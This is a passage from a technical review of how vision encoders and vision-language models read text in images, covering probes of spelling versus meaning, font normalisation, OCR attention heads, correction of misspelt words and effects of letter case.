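Δ = cos(*correct word*, *photograph*) − cos(*look-alike*, *photograph*)

In the early and middle layers, Δ was close to zero in all three encoders. In CLIP's deepest layers, both cosines fell, but the look-alike's fell further, so a gap grew in favour of the correct word. DINO and MAE showed no such gap.

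CLIP could also, to some extent, match written phrases such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" or "apple right of banana" to pictures of fruit on a plain background. Only the deepest layers did clearly better than chance, and the share of correct first choices stayed low. CLIP did best on number, less well on size and worst on direction. Any meaning the late layers assign to written text is much cruder than what a language model can extract from the same words.

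### Meaning or better spelling

Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, also found that meaning appears late, but they attribute most of the improvement in the later layers to spelling. To separate spelling from meaning, they built a dataset of synonym pairs, which share a meaning but look different, and paronym pairs, which look alike but differ in meaning. An encoder that had moved from form to meaning should bring the synonyms closer together and push the paronyms further apart.

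They also tracked the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at each layer, which is the smallest number of independent quantities needed to locate each vector in a set. If each image's vector had a thousand numbers but all the vectors lay on one curved sheet, two numbers would be enough to locate each one, so the intrinsic dimension would be 2. One way to estimate it is to count the neighbours within some distance of a point, then count again at twice the distance. The count roughly doubles on a line, rises fourfold on a sheet and rises eightfold in a solid. If doubling the distance multiplies the count by *k*, the estimated dimension is log₂ *k*.

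Wang and Ma found that spelling and meaning compete in the representation in the encoder's early layers. In later layers, accuracy on meaning rose as the intrinsic dimension fell. They attribute most of that rise to the encoder getting better at telling similar-looking words apart, and report that it clearly distinguishes words by meaning only in the final block. In their summary for general readers, they describe the encoder as treating words as visual textures through most of its layers.

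The fall in intrinsic dimension is consistent with the normalisation view, because discarding differences of font or position would reduce it. But discarding any other kind of variation would reduce it too, so the fall doesn't show what the encoder discarded. The encoder could also keep font information in a space of few dimensions. For example, ten fonts that differ only in weight and slant might add just two dimensions.

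The two studies agree closely on where meaning appears, since 0.9 of the depth is close to the final block, but they disagree about how much of the late change is meaning. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) provide numbers that help to settle this. They tested 14 vision models with 1,481 words and names plus 80 made-up words, and also gave this vocabulary to several language encoders as typed text.

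From each word's vector, they subtracted the vector for a control image, in which a scrambled texture replaced the letters. They averaged the result over 96 background photographs and then subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary. Their tests included 150 sets of three words, such as "torch", its synonym "flashlight" and the look-alike "touch". They also checked whether a capital was among the ten words nearest to its country's name, which happens by chance 0.6% of the time.

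| Encoder | Synonym closer than look-alike, out of 150 | Synonym among ten nearest | Capital among ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained vision transformer | 30 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| DINOv2-G | 12 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-H | 14 | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 17 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| CLIP-B | 13 | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| SigLIP2-B (trained with captions) | 1 | 6.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (typed text) | 124 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

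Even in CLIP's final layer, "torch" usually lies closer to "touch" than to "flashlight". Wang and Ma argue that spelling dominates comparisons between written words. Yet CLIP also places over half of the countries near their capitals, even though names like "germany" and "berlin" have little spelling in common. The vector therefore encodes meaning too, but meaning accounts for a smaller part of it than spelling does.

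This is consistent with the "horse" and "house" result. Karki and colleagues compared written words with photographs. A photograph of a horse has no letters, so spelling can't make it resemble either word, and even a small component of meaning can determine which word is closer. When both items are written words, spelling also contributes to the similarity and usually outweighs meaning.

Resemblance between look-alikes can also come from the pixels alone. An untrained network placed 33% of look-alikes among a word's ten nearest neighbours, because most of these pairs differ in one letter and the other letters stay in place. Adding an "s" to a centred word, by contrast, moves every letter sideways. DINOv2-L placed 44% of look-alikes among the nearest neighbours but only 12.5% of plurals. CLIP-B placed 85% of look-alikes there, and 99% of a combined set of plurals and base forms such as "disappear"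 and "appear". CLIP has evidently learned to recognise the same letters in a slightly different position, which is a limited kind of normalisation.

This study's depth results agree with those of the other two. Nouns grouped more by category from the middle layers onward in CLIP-B and the large DINOv3 models, while links between countries and capitals appeared only about 90% of the way through the layers or later.

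### Separate codes for the written word and the thing

Earlier studies disagreed on whether CLIP's image encoder uses the same representation for a word and the thing it names. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to both, which suggested that it does. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-Biased Image Classification*, tested the idea with a method from psychology. People classify a picture more slowly when a mismatched word is printed on it, and more slowly still if the word is related in meaning to the picture. Psychologists usually explain this by assuming that words and pictures activate the same concepts.

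Lemesle and colleagues printed each of 150 words over each of 274 pictures, making 41,100 images, and counted how often the word changed CLIP's classification. When CLIP chose among broad categories such as "animal" and the printed word was one of them, its answer changed in 92.8% of images. When it chose among specific objects and the word named one of them, its answer changed in 74.0%. The word also changed CLIP's answer in some images when it wasn't one of the options. Broad words changed 41.2% of the choices among specific objects, and specific words changed 28.3% of the choices among broad categories.

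If CLIP worked as people are thought to, words related to the picture should affect its answers differently from unrelated ones. Lemesle and colleagues measured how related each word was to CLIP's original answer and found similar values whether or not the answer changed. They also compared the similarities among the encoder's representations of the images and concluded that it represents the printed words separately from the pictures.

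The comparison with people is imperfect because reaction times can differ between two words even when the person answers correctly both times, while a count of changed answers misses such small effects. Also, when a word changes the answer in over 90% of images, related words can't change it much more often.

Materzyńska and colleagues found a partial connection in the same year. They discarded CLIP's text encoder and had the image encoder classify photographs by comparing them with images of the written category names. They got 10.58% of ImageNet photographs right this way, against 0.1% for guessing. The same model got 56.72% with typed captions instead of word images.

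CLIP's training objective helps explain why this connection is real but weak. It pulls a photograph of a dog and an image of the written word "dog" towards the same typed caption, "dog", but not directly towards each other. Matching images and captions in CLIP typically have a cosine of about 0.3. If the photograph and the word image each have a cosine of 0.3 with the caption and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. This makes both easy to match to the caption but not to each other.

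### A projection that isolates spelling

Materzyńska and colleagues also asked whether a simple calculation could separate CLIP's reading from its recognition of objects. They trained a matrix *W* that turns CLIP's 512-number output vector into a shorter one. Each training example contained a photograph, its caption, an image of an unrelated word, the same word as text, and a copy of the photograph with the word printed on it. Half the words were random strings of letters.

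For the "learn to spell" projection, they trained *W* to bring together vectors that share a written word and to separate those that share only the pictured object. For the "forget to spell" projection, they reversed these aims. In both cases, training also kept the following penalty low:

‖*I* − *WW*ᵀ‖

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the rows of *W* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. *W* then selects a set of directions from CLIP's space and can't stretch any of them to make up for missing information.

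| Accuracy | CLIP | "Learn to spell" | "Forget to spell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs matched to categories | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Images of real words matched to typed words | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Images of random strings matched to typed strings | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |

The spelling projection worked best with 64 dimensions. It improved reading by removing parts of the vector that only interfere with matching words by their letters. The other projection used 256 dimensions and removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to read while keeping most of its ability to recognise objects. Spelling therefore occupies a small set of directions in CLIP's final output that a single matrix can extract or remove.

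This suggests a way for a VLM as a whole to normalise fonts even if its encoder retains them. If the appearance of the letters lies mainly outside the directions that encode spelling, the network that connects the encoder to the language model could learn a similar projection that removes it. But appearance could equally lie within the 64 spelling directions, and the scores in the table can't distinguish these cases.

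### When reading appears in training

The order in which a CLIP model learns parallels the order of events across layers. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on up to 1.28 billion image–caption samples and tested each one at 32 points during training. Each of their 3,000 test items combined a caption, a matching picture, and an image of the caption written out in varied fonts, colours and positions. They generated the images from existing captions with FLUX.1 dev, a text-to-image model.

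Object recognition improved steadily from the start of training, but the ability to match an image of a written caption to its typed form stayed near zero until about 200 million samples and then rose sharply, regardless of total training length. Park and colleagues also tested 114 published models with various designs and training data, and found that reading also appeared in these when a model's ImageNet accuracy was about 40%.

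Reading may appear to start suddenly partly because the measure counts only the items where the right caption ranks first among the 3,000. A model could learn enough to move the right caption from rank 1,500 to rank 5 without improving its score. A measure based on average rank might show a more gradual start, but it wouldn't change the finding that reading comes after object recognition.

The model learned to match written captions to pictures later still, and remained much worse at it. After more than a billion samples, it ranked the right typed caption first for over 70% of the written captions, but the right picture first for only about 10%. A larger model reached about 20% on pictures. Park and colleagues suggest that much of the score on typed captions could come from spotting one or two distinctive words, without understanding the whole caption.

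Their training method may also encourage normalisation, because it randomly changes the colours and scale of the training images but leaves the captions the same. The task would be easier for an encoder that gives the same result for red and blue lettering. Models trained without these changes might retain more of the text's appearance, and comparing the two kinds of model would test this directly.

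### Larger models and more text in the training data

Captions are the most reliable way to connect written words with things, but not the only one. Karki and colleagues compared DINO models with 300 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two smaller models were trained on the same 2 billion images. The larger of these two improved mainly on spelling, and both lost some ability to recognise words in their deeper layers. The 7-billion-parameter model kept this ability and was the only DINO model with clear transfer between words and photographs. It was also trained on more images, 8 billion, so its advantage could come from size, data or both.

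They then looked at 2-billion-parameter models trained on images selected for containing text. One selection kept about half of the original collection, and the other only 1.3%, mostly documents, charts and tables. Both selections prevented the loss of word recognition in the deeper layers. Transfer to photographs improved only modestly and stayed well below that of CLIP or the largest DINO. Training on such images evidently helps an encoder recognise words more than it helps it connect them with the things they name.

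Gjølbye and colleagues found that larger models were not always better at connecting written words with photographs. Given a written name, DINOv3-H ranked photographs of the right category first out of 1,000 for more than half of the names. The median rank for DINOv3-7B, a larger model, was 154. Two other models with a billion parameters or more showed no connection between words and photographs.

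DINOv3-H learned by imitating the output of DINOv3-7B, so it may have acquired the connection from a model that needed much more data to find it. That doesn't explain why it surpassed DINOv3-7B, and Gjølbye and colleagues say they can't either. The DINOv3 training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, which often contain writing next to the things it describes. A model may learn the connection from such images without captions.

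### Why mixed-font probes do not show normalisation

Most of these experiments used several fonts, but a successful probe shows only that the word can be recovered despite the differences between fonts, not that the encoder represents them all alike. Training the probe on many fonts favours weights that are insensitive to font, so it can succeed even on vectors in which the font is easy to identify.

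The simplified formula *h*(*w*, *f*) = *m*(*w*) + *s*(*f*) shows this for the word comparisons by Gjølbye and colleagues. They rendered every word in the same six fonts and averaged each word's vectors, so every average contains the same contribution from *s*. Subtracting the average for the whole vocabulary then removes that contribution. The method works well for studying meaning, but under this formula it would give the same result whether the encoder retained every detail of the font or none.

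One of their results suggests that rendering still matters in single images. With four renderings of each word instead of 96, DINOv3-H found only about 2% of the synonyms, so bringing out the meaning required averaging over more images. The images also differed in background, size and position, so font may be only a small part of the interference.

Karki and colleagues leave open whether a probe can recognise a word in a new font. To show that it can, they would need several images of each word, with some fonts kept out of training. Their appendix lists 143 text images for 143 categories, or one per category. They don't say how they divided renderings between training and testing when they measured word recognition.

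### Training on one font and testing on another

Vennam and colleagues came closer to the right test. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in a single font, and the probes often did nearly as well in other fonts. The full results, for two CLIP models and two sets of reviews, vary more than the best examples suggest. The table compares Roboto, which the models read well, with the calligraphic Grey Qo, which they read badly. A score of about 0.5 is chance level.

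| Model and reviews | Trained and tested on Roboto | Trained on Roboto, tested on Grey Qo | Trained and tested on Grey Qo | Trained on Grey Qo, tested on Roboto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, MR | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| OpenCLIP, SST-2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| LAION-CLIP, MR | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| LAION-CLIP, SST-2 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Transfer from Roboto to Grey Qo supports the familiarity view, but transfer in the opposite direction fits it less well. If both fonts shared one representation of sentiment and Grey Qo only weakened it, a probe trained on Grey Qo should do better on Roboto, where the signal is stronger. In two of the four cases it did clearly worse. These probes seem to have learned something specific to Grey Qo, so the vectors must still contain some information about the font.

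A font might add the same amount to the probe's result for every review, which could push most reviews over the line between negative and positive without changing their order. One way to detect this is to measure the probability that the probe gives a random positive review a higher value than a random negative one. If that probability stayed the same across fonts while the ordinary score fell, the font would only have shifted the vectors and left the meaning intact.

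A larger failure is probably an error. With OpenCLIP on the MR reviews, the probe trained on Roboto scored 0.57 on Dancing Script, a flowing handwriting font. Probes trained on seven fonts, including the similar brush script Pacifico, all scored between 0.57 and 0.60, and a probe trained on Dancing Script itself scored 0.65. Yet a probe trained on Kenia, a decorative font that looks nothing like Dancing Script, scored 0.70. Kenia is one of three fonts with high scores, and these are the three that follow Dancing Script in the list, which suggests that the test data changed partway through. Roboto transferred to Dancing Script much better with the other model or the other reviews, scoring 0.65 to 0.74.

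Vennam and colleagues also compared how the encoder and the language model Llama 3 arrange 1,000 image captions by similarity. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is higher when two models treat the same captions as alike. OpenCLIP's image encoder scored 0.27 on captions in Kenia, 0.24 in Times New Roman and 0.13 in Grey Qo, but at most 0.07 on images of scrambled or enciphered text. OpenCLIP's text encoder scored 0.23 on the typed captions. The image encoder therefore captures about as much of the structure of meaning from several quite different fonts as the text encoder does from typed text, but loses nearly half of it with Grey Qo.

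The study, a short workshop paper, examines only sentiment and only at the encoder's final output, so it can't show at which layer the representations of different fonts begin to converge. It also has no probe that identifies the font.

### Probing for the font itself

Chen and colleagues come closest to the missing font probe. Their probe could often identify the font from DINOv2's final summary vector, so DINOv2 clearly retains font information. CLIP might discard more of it, since captions rarely mention typefaces, so this result may not apply to the encoders in most VLMs.

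*Total Disentanglement of Font Images into Style and Character Class Features* (2024) trained a small network to divide each image of a letter into two sets of numbers, one for the style and one for the identity of the letter. On a collection of Adobe fonts, a classifier identified the font with 51.55% accuracy from the style numbers and 1.45% from the letter numbers, which retained almost no information about the font. If a vision encoder normalised fonts, a font probe on its late layers should have an accuracy closer to the second figure.

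Probes for script, such as Latin or Cyrillic, offer a looser comparison. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that take in all text as images and trained a probe at each layer to tell ten scripts apart. On languages left out of the probe's training, accuracy stayed nearly perfect through every layer in two of the models and declined in the last layers of two others. Even similar models can therefore differ in whether their late layers discard a visual property. However, script is more useful to a model than font because it helps identify the language.

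A direct test of normalisation would run two probes at every layer of the same encoder. One would learn to recognise words in some fonts and be tested on the same words in other fonts. The other would learn to recognise fonts from some words and be tested on different words. The possible results have different meanings:

| Word probe on new fonts | Font probe on new words | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
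| As good as on the training fonts | Near chance | The encoder has discarded the font |
| As good as on the training fonts | Well above chance | The encoder retains the font separately from the word, and later stages can use or ignore it |
| Worse, although a probe trained on the new font does well | Well above chance | The font changes how the encoder represents the word |
| Worse, and a probe trained on the new font also does badly | Any result | The encoder reads that font poorly |

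The fonts would need equal letter heights in pixels and similar transcription scores, or the font probe might only be detecting size or blur. An untrained encoder would supply a baseline, because some differences between fonts survive any processing of the pixels. If the font probe scored near chance, it would need repeating with a more flexible classifier, since a linear one can miss information that a language model could extract.

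Vennam and colleagues used one summary vector for the whole image, but the language model in a VLM usually receives a separate vector for each patch or small group of patches. Local details such as stroke thickness and serif shape could be lost from the summary vector and still reach the language model through the patch vectors, so the two probes should use the patch vectors as well.

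## How the language model copies or corrects text in images

The vision encoder's output contains the words of a text, but the language model must still output the right ones at the right moment. To answer a question about an invoice number, for example, it must find the few visual tokens that show the number and produce the matching text tokens one at a time. Researchers have searched the language model, mainly its attention heads, for the parts that do this.

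An attention head moves information between positions in the input. Each time the model produces a token, the head gives a weight *αⱼ* to every earlier position *j*, whether that position holds a visual token or a typed one. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted sum:

*o* = Σⱼ *αⱼ* *vⱼ*

Here *vⱼ* is a vector that the head computes from the contents of position *j*. The weights determine where the head gets its information, and the vectors determine what it passes on. Even a small model like Qwen2-VL-2B has 336 heads, 12 in each of its 28 layers.

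### Finding the heads that read

*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a test that Wu and colleagues devised for typed text. In the original test, a long passage contains one odd fact, such as a passkey, and the model has to repeat it. An attention head earns a point whenever the model outputs a token of the answer while the head's largest attention weight is on that same token in the passage. Heads that often do this are essentially copying text, and Wu and colleagues call them retrieval heads.

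Baek and colleagues drew the passages as sets of 2 to 12 images and recorded where each character of the answer was. Patches that overlapped those characters counted as evidence. The OCR score of a head (for optical character recognition) is

OCR score = (answer tokens output while the head's largest weight is on an evidence patch) / (all answer tokens)

A head's score is the share of the answer's tokens for which its largest weight is on an evidence patch, so a head that does this for three of four tokens scores 0.75. To count as an OCR head, a head had to average more than 0.1 over 1,200 tests and exceed 0.1 in at least 120 of them. In the Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 models, about 3 to 6% of heads copied typed text, and on average 91% more heads than that took part in reading images.

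An attention head can attend to a word without affecting the output, so it is more important to test what happens when the head is removed. Baek and colleagues masked 20 heads at a time to remove their contribution, and measured the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones (F1, from 0 to 100).

| Model and test | Random heads masked | OCR heads masked | Text-copying heads masked |
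|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, document images (DocVQA) | 75.1 | 59.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, typed passages (Natural Questions) | 57.3 | 56.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, typed passages (HotpotQA) | 48.9 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, document images (DocVQA) | 38.3 | 24.2 | 38.2 |
| InternVL2-8B, typed passages (Natural Questions) | 57.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| InternVL2-8B, typed passages (HotpotQA) | 33.5 | 34.8 | 25.7 |

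Masking the OCR heads lowered both models' scores by 14 to 15 points on document images but barely lowered them on typed passages, so these heads matter specifically for text in images. The results for text-copying heads are less clear-cut. Masking them in Qwen2-VL-7B also lowered its score on document images by 8 points, and masking them in InternVL2-8B did not lower its score on Natural Questions.

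### Whether reading and copying use the same heads

Baek and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of head are clearly distinct. Their evidence is the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of heads (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one), which was 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B.

This measure is low whenever one set is much larger than the other. If OCR heads outnumbered text-copying heads by 91% in each model, the similarity couldn't exceed 0.52 even if every text-copying head were also an OCR head. A value of 0.347 would then mean that about three quarters of the text-copying heads in Qwen2-VL-7B were also OCR heads. For InternVL2-8B, the same calculation gives about a third. Another result also suggests an overlap. When Qwen2-VL-7B reasoned step by step about text in images, its top ten text-copying heads had an average OCR score of 0.29, compared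 with 0.40 for its top ten OCR heads.

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had two smaller models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, transcribe running text, tables and formulas in full. Their scoring was also stricter, because it required a head's largest attention weight to be on the characters the model was writing at that moment. They ranked all the heads by this score, ranked them separately for copying typed text, and compared the top 20 in each list. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the lists shared 13 heads for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. In Qwen3-VL-2B, they shared 15, 15 and 13. Two random lists would share about one. Even the smallest overlap, 13 of 20, gives a Jaccard similarity of 13/27, or 0.48, which is higher than both of Baek and colleagues' values.

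Huangfu and colleagues then switched off the heads for one task and tested the other. Without its top 20 text-copying heads, the share of characters that would need editing in Qwen2-VL-2B's transcriptions of running text in images rose from 11% to 62%. Without its top 20 heads for reading running text, the model's recall on the typed-text test fell from 0.91 to 0.36. In Qwen3-VL-2B, switching off 27 heads for reading running text lowered recall only from 1.00 to 0.97, but switching off the 27 for reading tables lowered it to 0.41.

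To test whether the shared heads matter for visual tasks in general, Qwen2-VL-2B was asked whether certain objects were present in photographs. Switching off the shared heads lowered accuracy by less than 0.6 points, not significantly more than switching off random heads did.

The studies may disagree partly because the models differ. Huangfu and colleagues compared reading heads with text-copying heads only in Qwen models, while the low overlap in the earlier study is most convincing for InternVL2-8B. The tasks also differ, since finding a passkey in a dozen images requires a search, while transcribing a page mostly requires tracking the current position in the text. Running the transcription test on InternVL2-8B would help to separate these explanations. In the Qwen family, at least, the evidence suggests that reading and copying largely share a mechanism.

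### What the heads pass on

Huangfu and colleagues also tested what information the shared heads carry. They made 184 pairs of text images that differed in one character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". While Qwen2-VL-2B processed image A, they kept the heads' weights as they were and replaced only the vectors from the patches that showed the character (the set *E*) with those from image B:

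*o*′ = *o* + Σ *αⱼ* (*vⱼ*ᴮ − *vⱼ*ᴬ), summed over the patches *j* in *E*

On average, this multiplied the odds of B's character against A's by about 88. The same change in random heads multiplied them by about 2, and replacing vectors from elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. The heads therefore carry information about which character is at a particular place. That information also reaches the output in other ways, because the model still output A's character. In the example with the scores, the odds of "8" against "3" rose from about 1 in 144,000 to about 1 in 850.

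Huangfu and colleagues next trained both models on 12,000 transcription examples to see how a general model becomes a specialist. Of the 20 most important reading heads for each kind of content, 17 to 20 were the same before and after, but their relative importance changed. In Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, the top 20 heads' share of the total OCR score for running text rose from 69.0% to 72.1%. They conclude that specialist training mainly reweights existing heads. But this result is unsurprising, because the training was brief and used LoRA, which limits how much a model can change. Longer training might produce new reading heads.

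### Heads that put images into words

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) looked for reading heads by what they output rather than where they attend. They printed random words on 1,024 photographs and translated each head's output directly into probabilities for words in the model's vocabulary. The heads that gave the printed word the highest probability were mostly in the late layers. Disabling the top 10% of them destroyed the ability to read in all four models tested, from Qwen3-VL-2B to Llava-Next-34B.

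These heads also process parts of an image that contain no text. When Feucht and colleagues forced the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to take their information from a bird's wing, the model output "feathers". In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two highest-scoring heads attended to a subtitle when the prompt asked for a transcription, and to a mouse in the same image when it asked what animal was there. Reading a word may therefore be one case of a more general operation that finds the relevant part of an image and puts its content into words.

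Feucht and colleagues combined the heads' weights into a single matrix:

*L* = Σ *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ, summed over the chosen heads

In each attention head, *W*ᵥ extracts information from a position and *W*ₒ converts it to the form the rest of the model uses. Multiplying a visual token's vector by *L* and translating the result into words from the model's vocabulary gives a label for that part of the image, such as "cloud" for a patch of cloud. This works even at the first layer of the language model, so the encoder's vectors already contain this information in a form these heads can use.

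They also used an approximate inverse of *L* to edit what an image seems to contain. When they replaced the "ant" component with one for "iPod" in all of Qwen3-VL-2B's visual tokens, the model described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish on a plant stem, so the edit had changed the object but kept the ant's colour. The same edit on a written word could test the retention view. Researchers could replace the "horse" component with one for "table" in the visual tokens for an image of the word "horse" in script lettering. If the model then reported the word "table" in script, it would be representing the word separately from its appearance.

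In a preliminary test by Feucht and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 93% of words printed on photographs but only 5% of words on a white background. Llava-Next-34B transcribed 80% and 75% respectively. White backgrounds can't be the whole cause, since Qwen3-VL-8B had no such trouble with black text on white in the arithmetic tests by Sun and colleagues. A single large coloured word on an otherwise empty image may be unusual in its training data, but Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate this.

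### The same word as text, lettering and photograph

If a model converts text and images to a common representation, the typed word "horse", an image of the written word and a photograph of a horse should produce similar vectors. Van Sprang and colleagues compared these three forms for 1,000 ImageNet samples, using the open models from their tests of answer consistency. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in an item. They checked how often the item's closest match in another form, by cosine similarity, was its own counterpart, and kept the score from the best layer.

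Images of written words matched the typed words more often than photographs did. Models with higher matching scores also tended to be more consistent, giving the same answer whether a question was typed, pictured or a mix of the two. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent answers arise because typed and pictured content occupy different regions of the model's vector space.

The correlation doesn't show that more similar vectors make a model's answers more consistent, because a weak model could do badly on both measures for unrelated reasons. Consistency ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 84.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the models differ in much more than the similarity of their vectors. Van Sprang and colleagues propose testing the cause directly by training a model to make the vectors more similar and seeing whether its answers become more consistent.

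An image's vector can also encode much about the look of the letters even when the matching score is high, because the score requires only that the right word be the nearest of 1,000. An image of "horse" with a cosine of 0.31 to the typed word "horse" and 0.30 to every other word would count as a perfect match, although most of its vector would have nothing to do with which word it showed.

### Replacing misspelt words

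Copying isn't the only way to produce a correct transcript. A language model can often guess the next word from the preceding ones, and the guess may override the letters in the image. Researchers at Amazon measured this by introducing errors on purpose. Lee, Mohta and colleagues, in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, took 1,706 documents from arXiv and GitHub and altered some of the words of four or more letters in three ways:

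- random: every letter replaced with a random one ("standard" becomes "xkpmewqi")
- scrambled: the inner letters shuffled ("sdanartd")
- look-alike: some letters replaced with similar ones ("stsnbard")

They rendered the altered documents as pages and asked seven models to convert them to formatted text without adding anything. Two were general VLMs (Qwen3-VL), four were VLMs built for OCR, and one was Tesseract, a traditional OCR program. These are the results for the arXiv documents. The first three columns of numbers give the loss in word accuracy (F1), in points, compared with the unaltered documents, and a minus sign marks a slight gain. The last two give the share of wrongly transcribed altered words for which the model wrote the original word.

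| Model | Loss, random | Loss, scrambled | Loss, look-alike | Original restored, scrambled | Original restored, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.9 | 11.4 | 14.2 | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.9 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 69% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 45% | 38% |
| MinerU2.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 18% | 50% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 33% | 63% |
| GLM-OCR | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 25% | 66% |
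| Tesseract | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0% | 15% |

The restoration rates are percentages of each model's errors, not of all altered words. GLM-OCR restored the original word in 66% of its errors on look-alike words, but it made few errors. Lee and colleagues don't report how many altered words each model got wrong. About 12% of the words in the arXiv documents were altered, so Qwen3-VL-235B's loss of 12.4 points suggests that it got a large share of them wrong, though this depends on how the score counts repeated words.

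Qwen3-VL-235B provides the clearest evidence that models correct words they could have transcribed correctly. It lost only 1.9 points on random strings, so it can transcribe them. Its much larger loss on look-alike words must come mostly from their resemblance to real words. Qwen3-VL-4B lost nearly 10 points on random strings and restored the original in under 1% of its errors on them, so some of its errors are ordinary misreadings.

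The scrambled words are better evidence of correction than the look-alike ones. Misreading a single "s" as an "a" can restore a word by accident, which may be why Tesseract restored the word in 15% of its few errors. Misreading is very unlikely to put six shuffled letters back in order, and Tesseract never did so on these documents.

### Normalisation carried too far

A simple model of the process is that the reader combines the evidence in the image with an expectation from the context:

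*P*(word | image, context) ∝ *P*(image | word) × *P*(word | context)

Suppose an image shows the misspelling "prbolem", and the pixels favour "prbolem" over "problem" by 50 to 1, but the rest of the sentence makes "problem" 1,000 times as likely as "prbolem". The combined odds are 20 to 1 for "problem", so the model will transcribe the misspelling as "problem". A VLM need not calculate this explicitly, but training on mostly correct text rewards similar behaviour. The same expectation helps the model read "problem" correctly when the word is spelled correctly but a letter is smudged.

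Normalisation is useful when it gives "problem" in Arial and "problem" in a brush script the same representation, because the letters are the same. Correction also treats different spellings as the same word. This rarely does harm when the model is summarising a report or answering questions about it, but Lee and colleagues name legal documents, medical records, historical manuscripts and forensic analysis as cases where it does. A historian may want the spelling that a clerk used in 1650, and a lawyer may need to know that a contract misspells a party's name. The corrected transcript looks more reliable than an accurate one, so a reader who doesn't check the image won't notice the change.

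Lee and colleagues recommend traditional programs or carefully chosen OCR models for such work. They didn't test whether telling a VLM to preserve spelling errors would help.

Correction also makes the font experiments harder to interpret. Van Sprang and colleagues treated a perfect transcript as proof that a model had read the text, but a model could produce one by guessing letters it couldn't make out. In some cases where the answer changes with the font despite a perfect transcript, the model may therefore still have been unsure of some letters. Random strings avoid this problem, which is why Zhong and colleagues used them to measure legibility.

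None of the studies compared fonts in these measurements. Van Sprang and colleagues varied the font only when testing answers, and Feucht and colleagues used random colours without comparing them. So we don't know whether the same heads process print and handwriting, or whether they pass on how a word looks as well as which word it is. Baek and colleagues found that "1" and "i" share four of their top five heads, and that "9", "g" and "q" share three, which might mean that letter shape affects which heads respond. But two of the heads appear in both groups, so some heads may rank high for every character.

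The swapping experiment by Huangfu and colleagues could directly test whether the heads carry a word's style as well as its letters if the two images showed the same word in different fonts. The heads would be carrying style if replacing the vectors changed which font the model named. The formula also predicts more correction in fonts that are hard to read. If a brush script reduced the evidence for "prbolem" from 50:1 to 2:1, the odds for "problem" would rise from 20:1 to 500:1. Rendering the altered documents in several fonts would test this prediction.

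## Letter case in prompts and in images

A VLM could be sensitive to letter case in typed text but not in images, or the reverse. Nearly all controlled experiments so far concern typed text.

### Capitals in the prompt

The broadest study is by Dillitzer and colleagues, who tested seven ordinary language models, two that reason at length before answering, and four VLMs. They changed only the case of the typed text. In each text they picked out a target, which in the question-answering tests was the correct answer. They tried 15 patterns in five families:

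| Family | Example with "copper" as the target |
|---|---|
| Same case throughout | THE BEST CONDUCTOR IS COPPER |
| Target in capitals | the best conductor is COPPER |
| Target in title case | the best conductor is Copper |
| Target in alternating case | the best conductor is cOpPeR |
| Target de-emphasised | THE BEST CONDUCTOR IS copper |

They then measured how much of the model's attention went to the target. If *αⱼ* is the attention weight on token *j* in the final layer, averaged over heads, the attention on a target *A* is

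*M* = (sum of *αⱼ* over the tokens in *A*) / (sum of *αⱼ* over all tokens in the text)

Before Qwen2.5-7B generated any text, the target received 4.2% of the attention in its usual case, 6.3% in capitals and 7.0% in alternating case, averaged over three tests. Title case made little difference.

The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In the last two columns, the rest of the text was in lower case.

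| Model | Usual case | All capitals | Correct answer in capitals | Correct answer in alternating case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.53 | 21.70 | 29.51 | 18.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.59 | 28.10 | 44.39 | 21.11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.46 | 13.30 | 16.96 | 17.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.94 | 23.86 | 32.17 | 19.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.84 | 29.68 | 45.14 | 22.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.07 | 39.57 | 41.65 | 32.59 |
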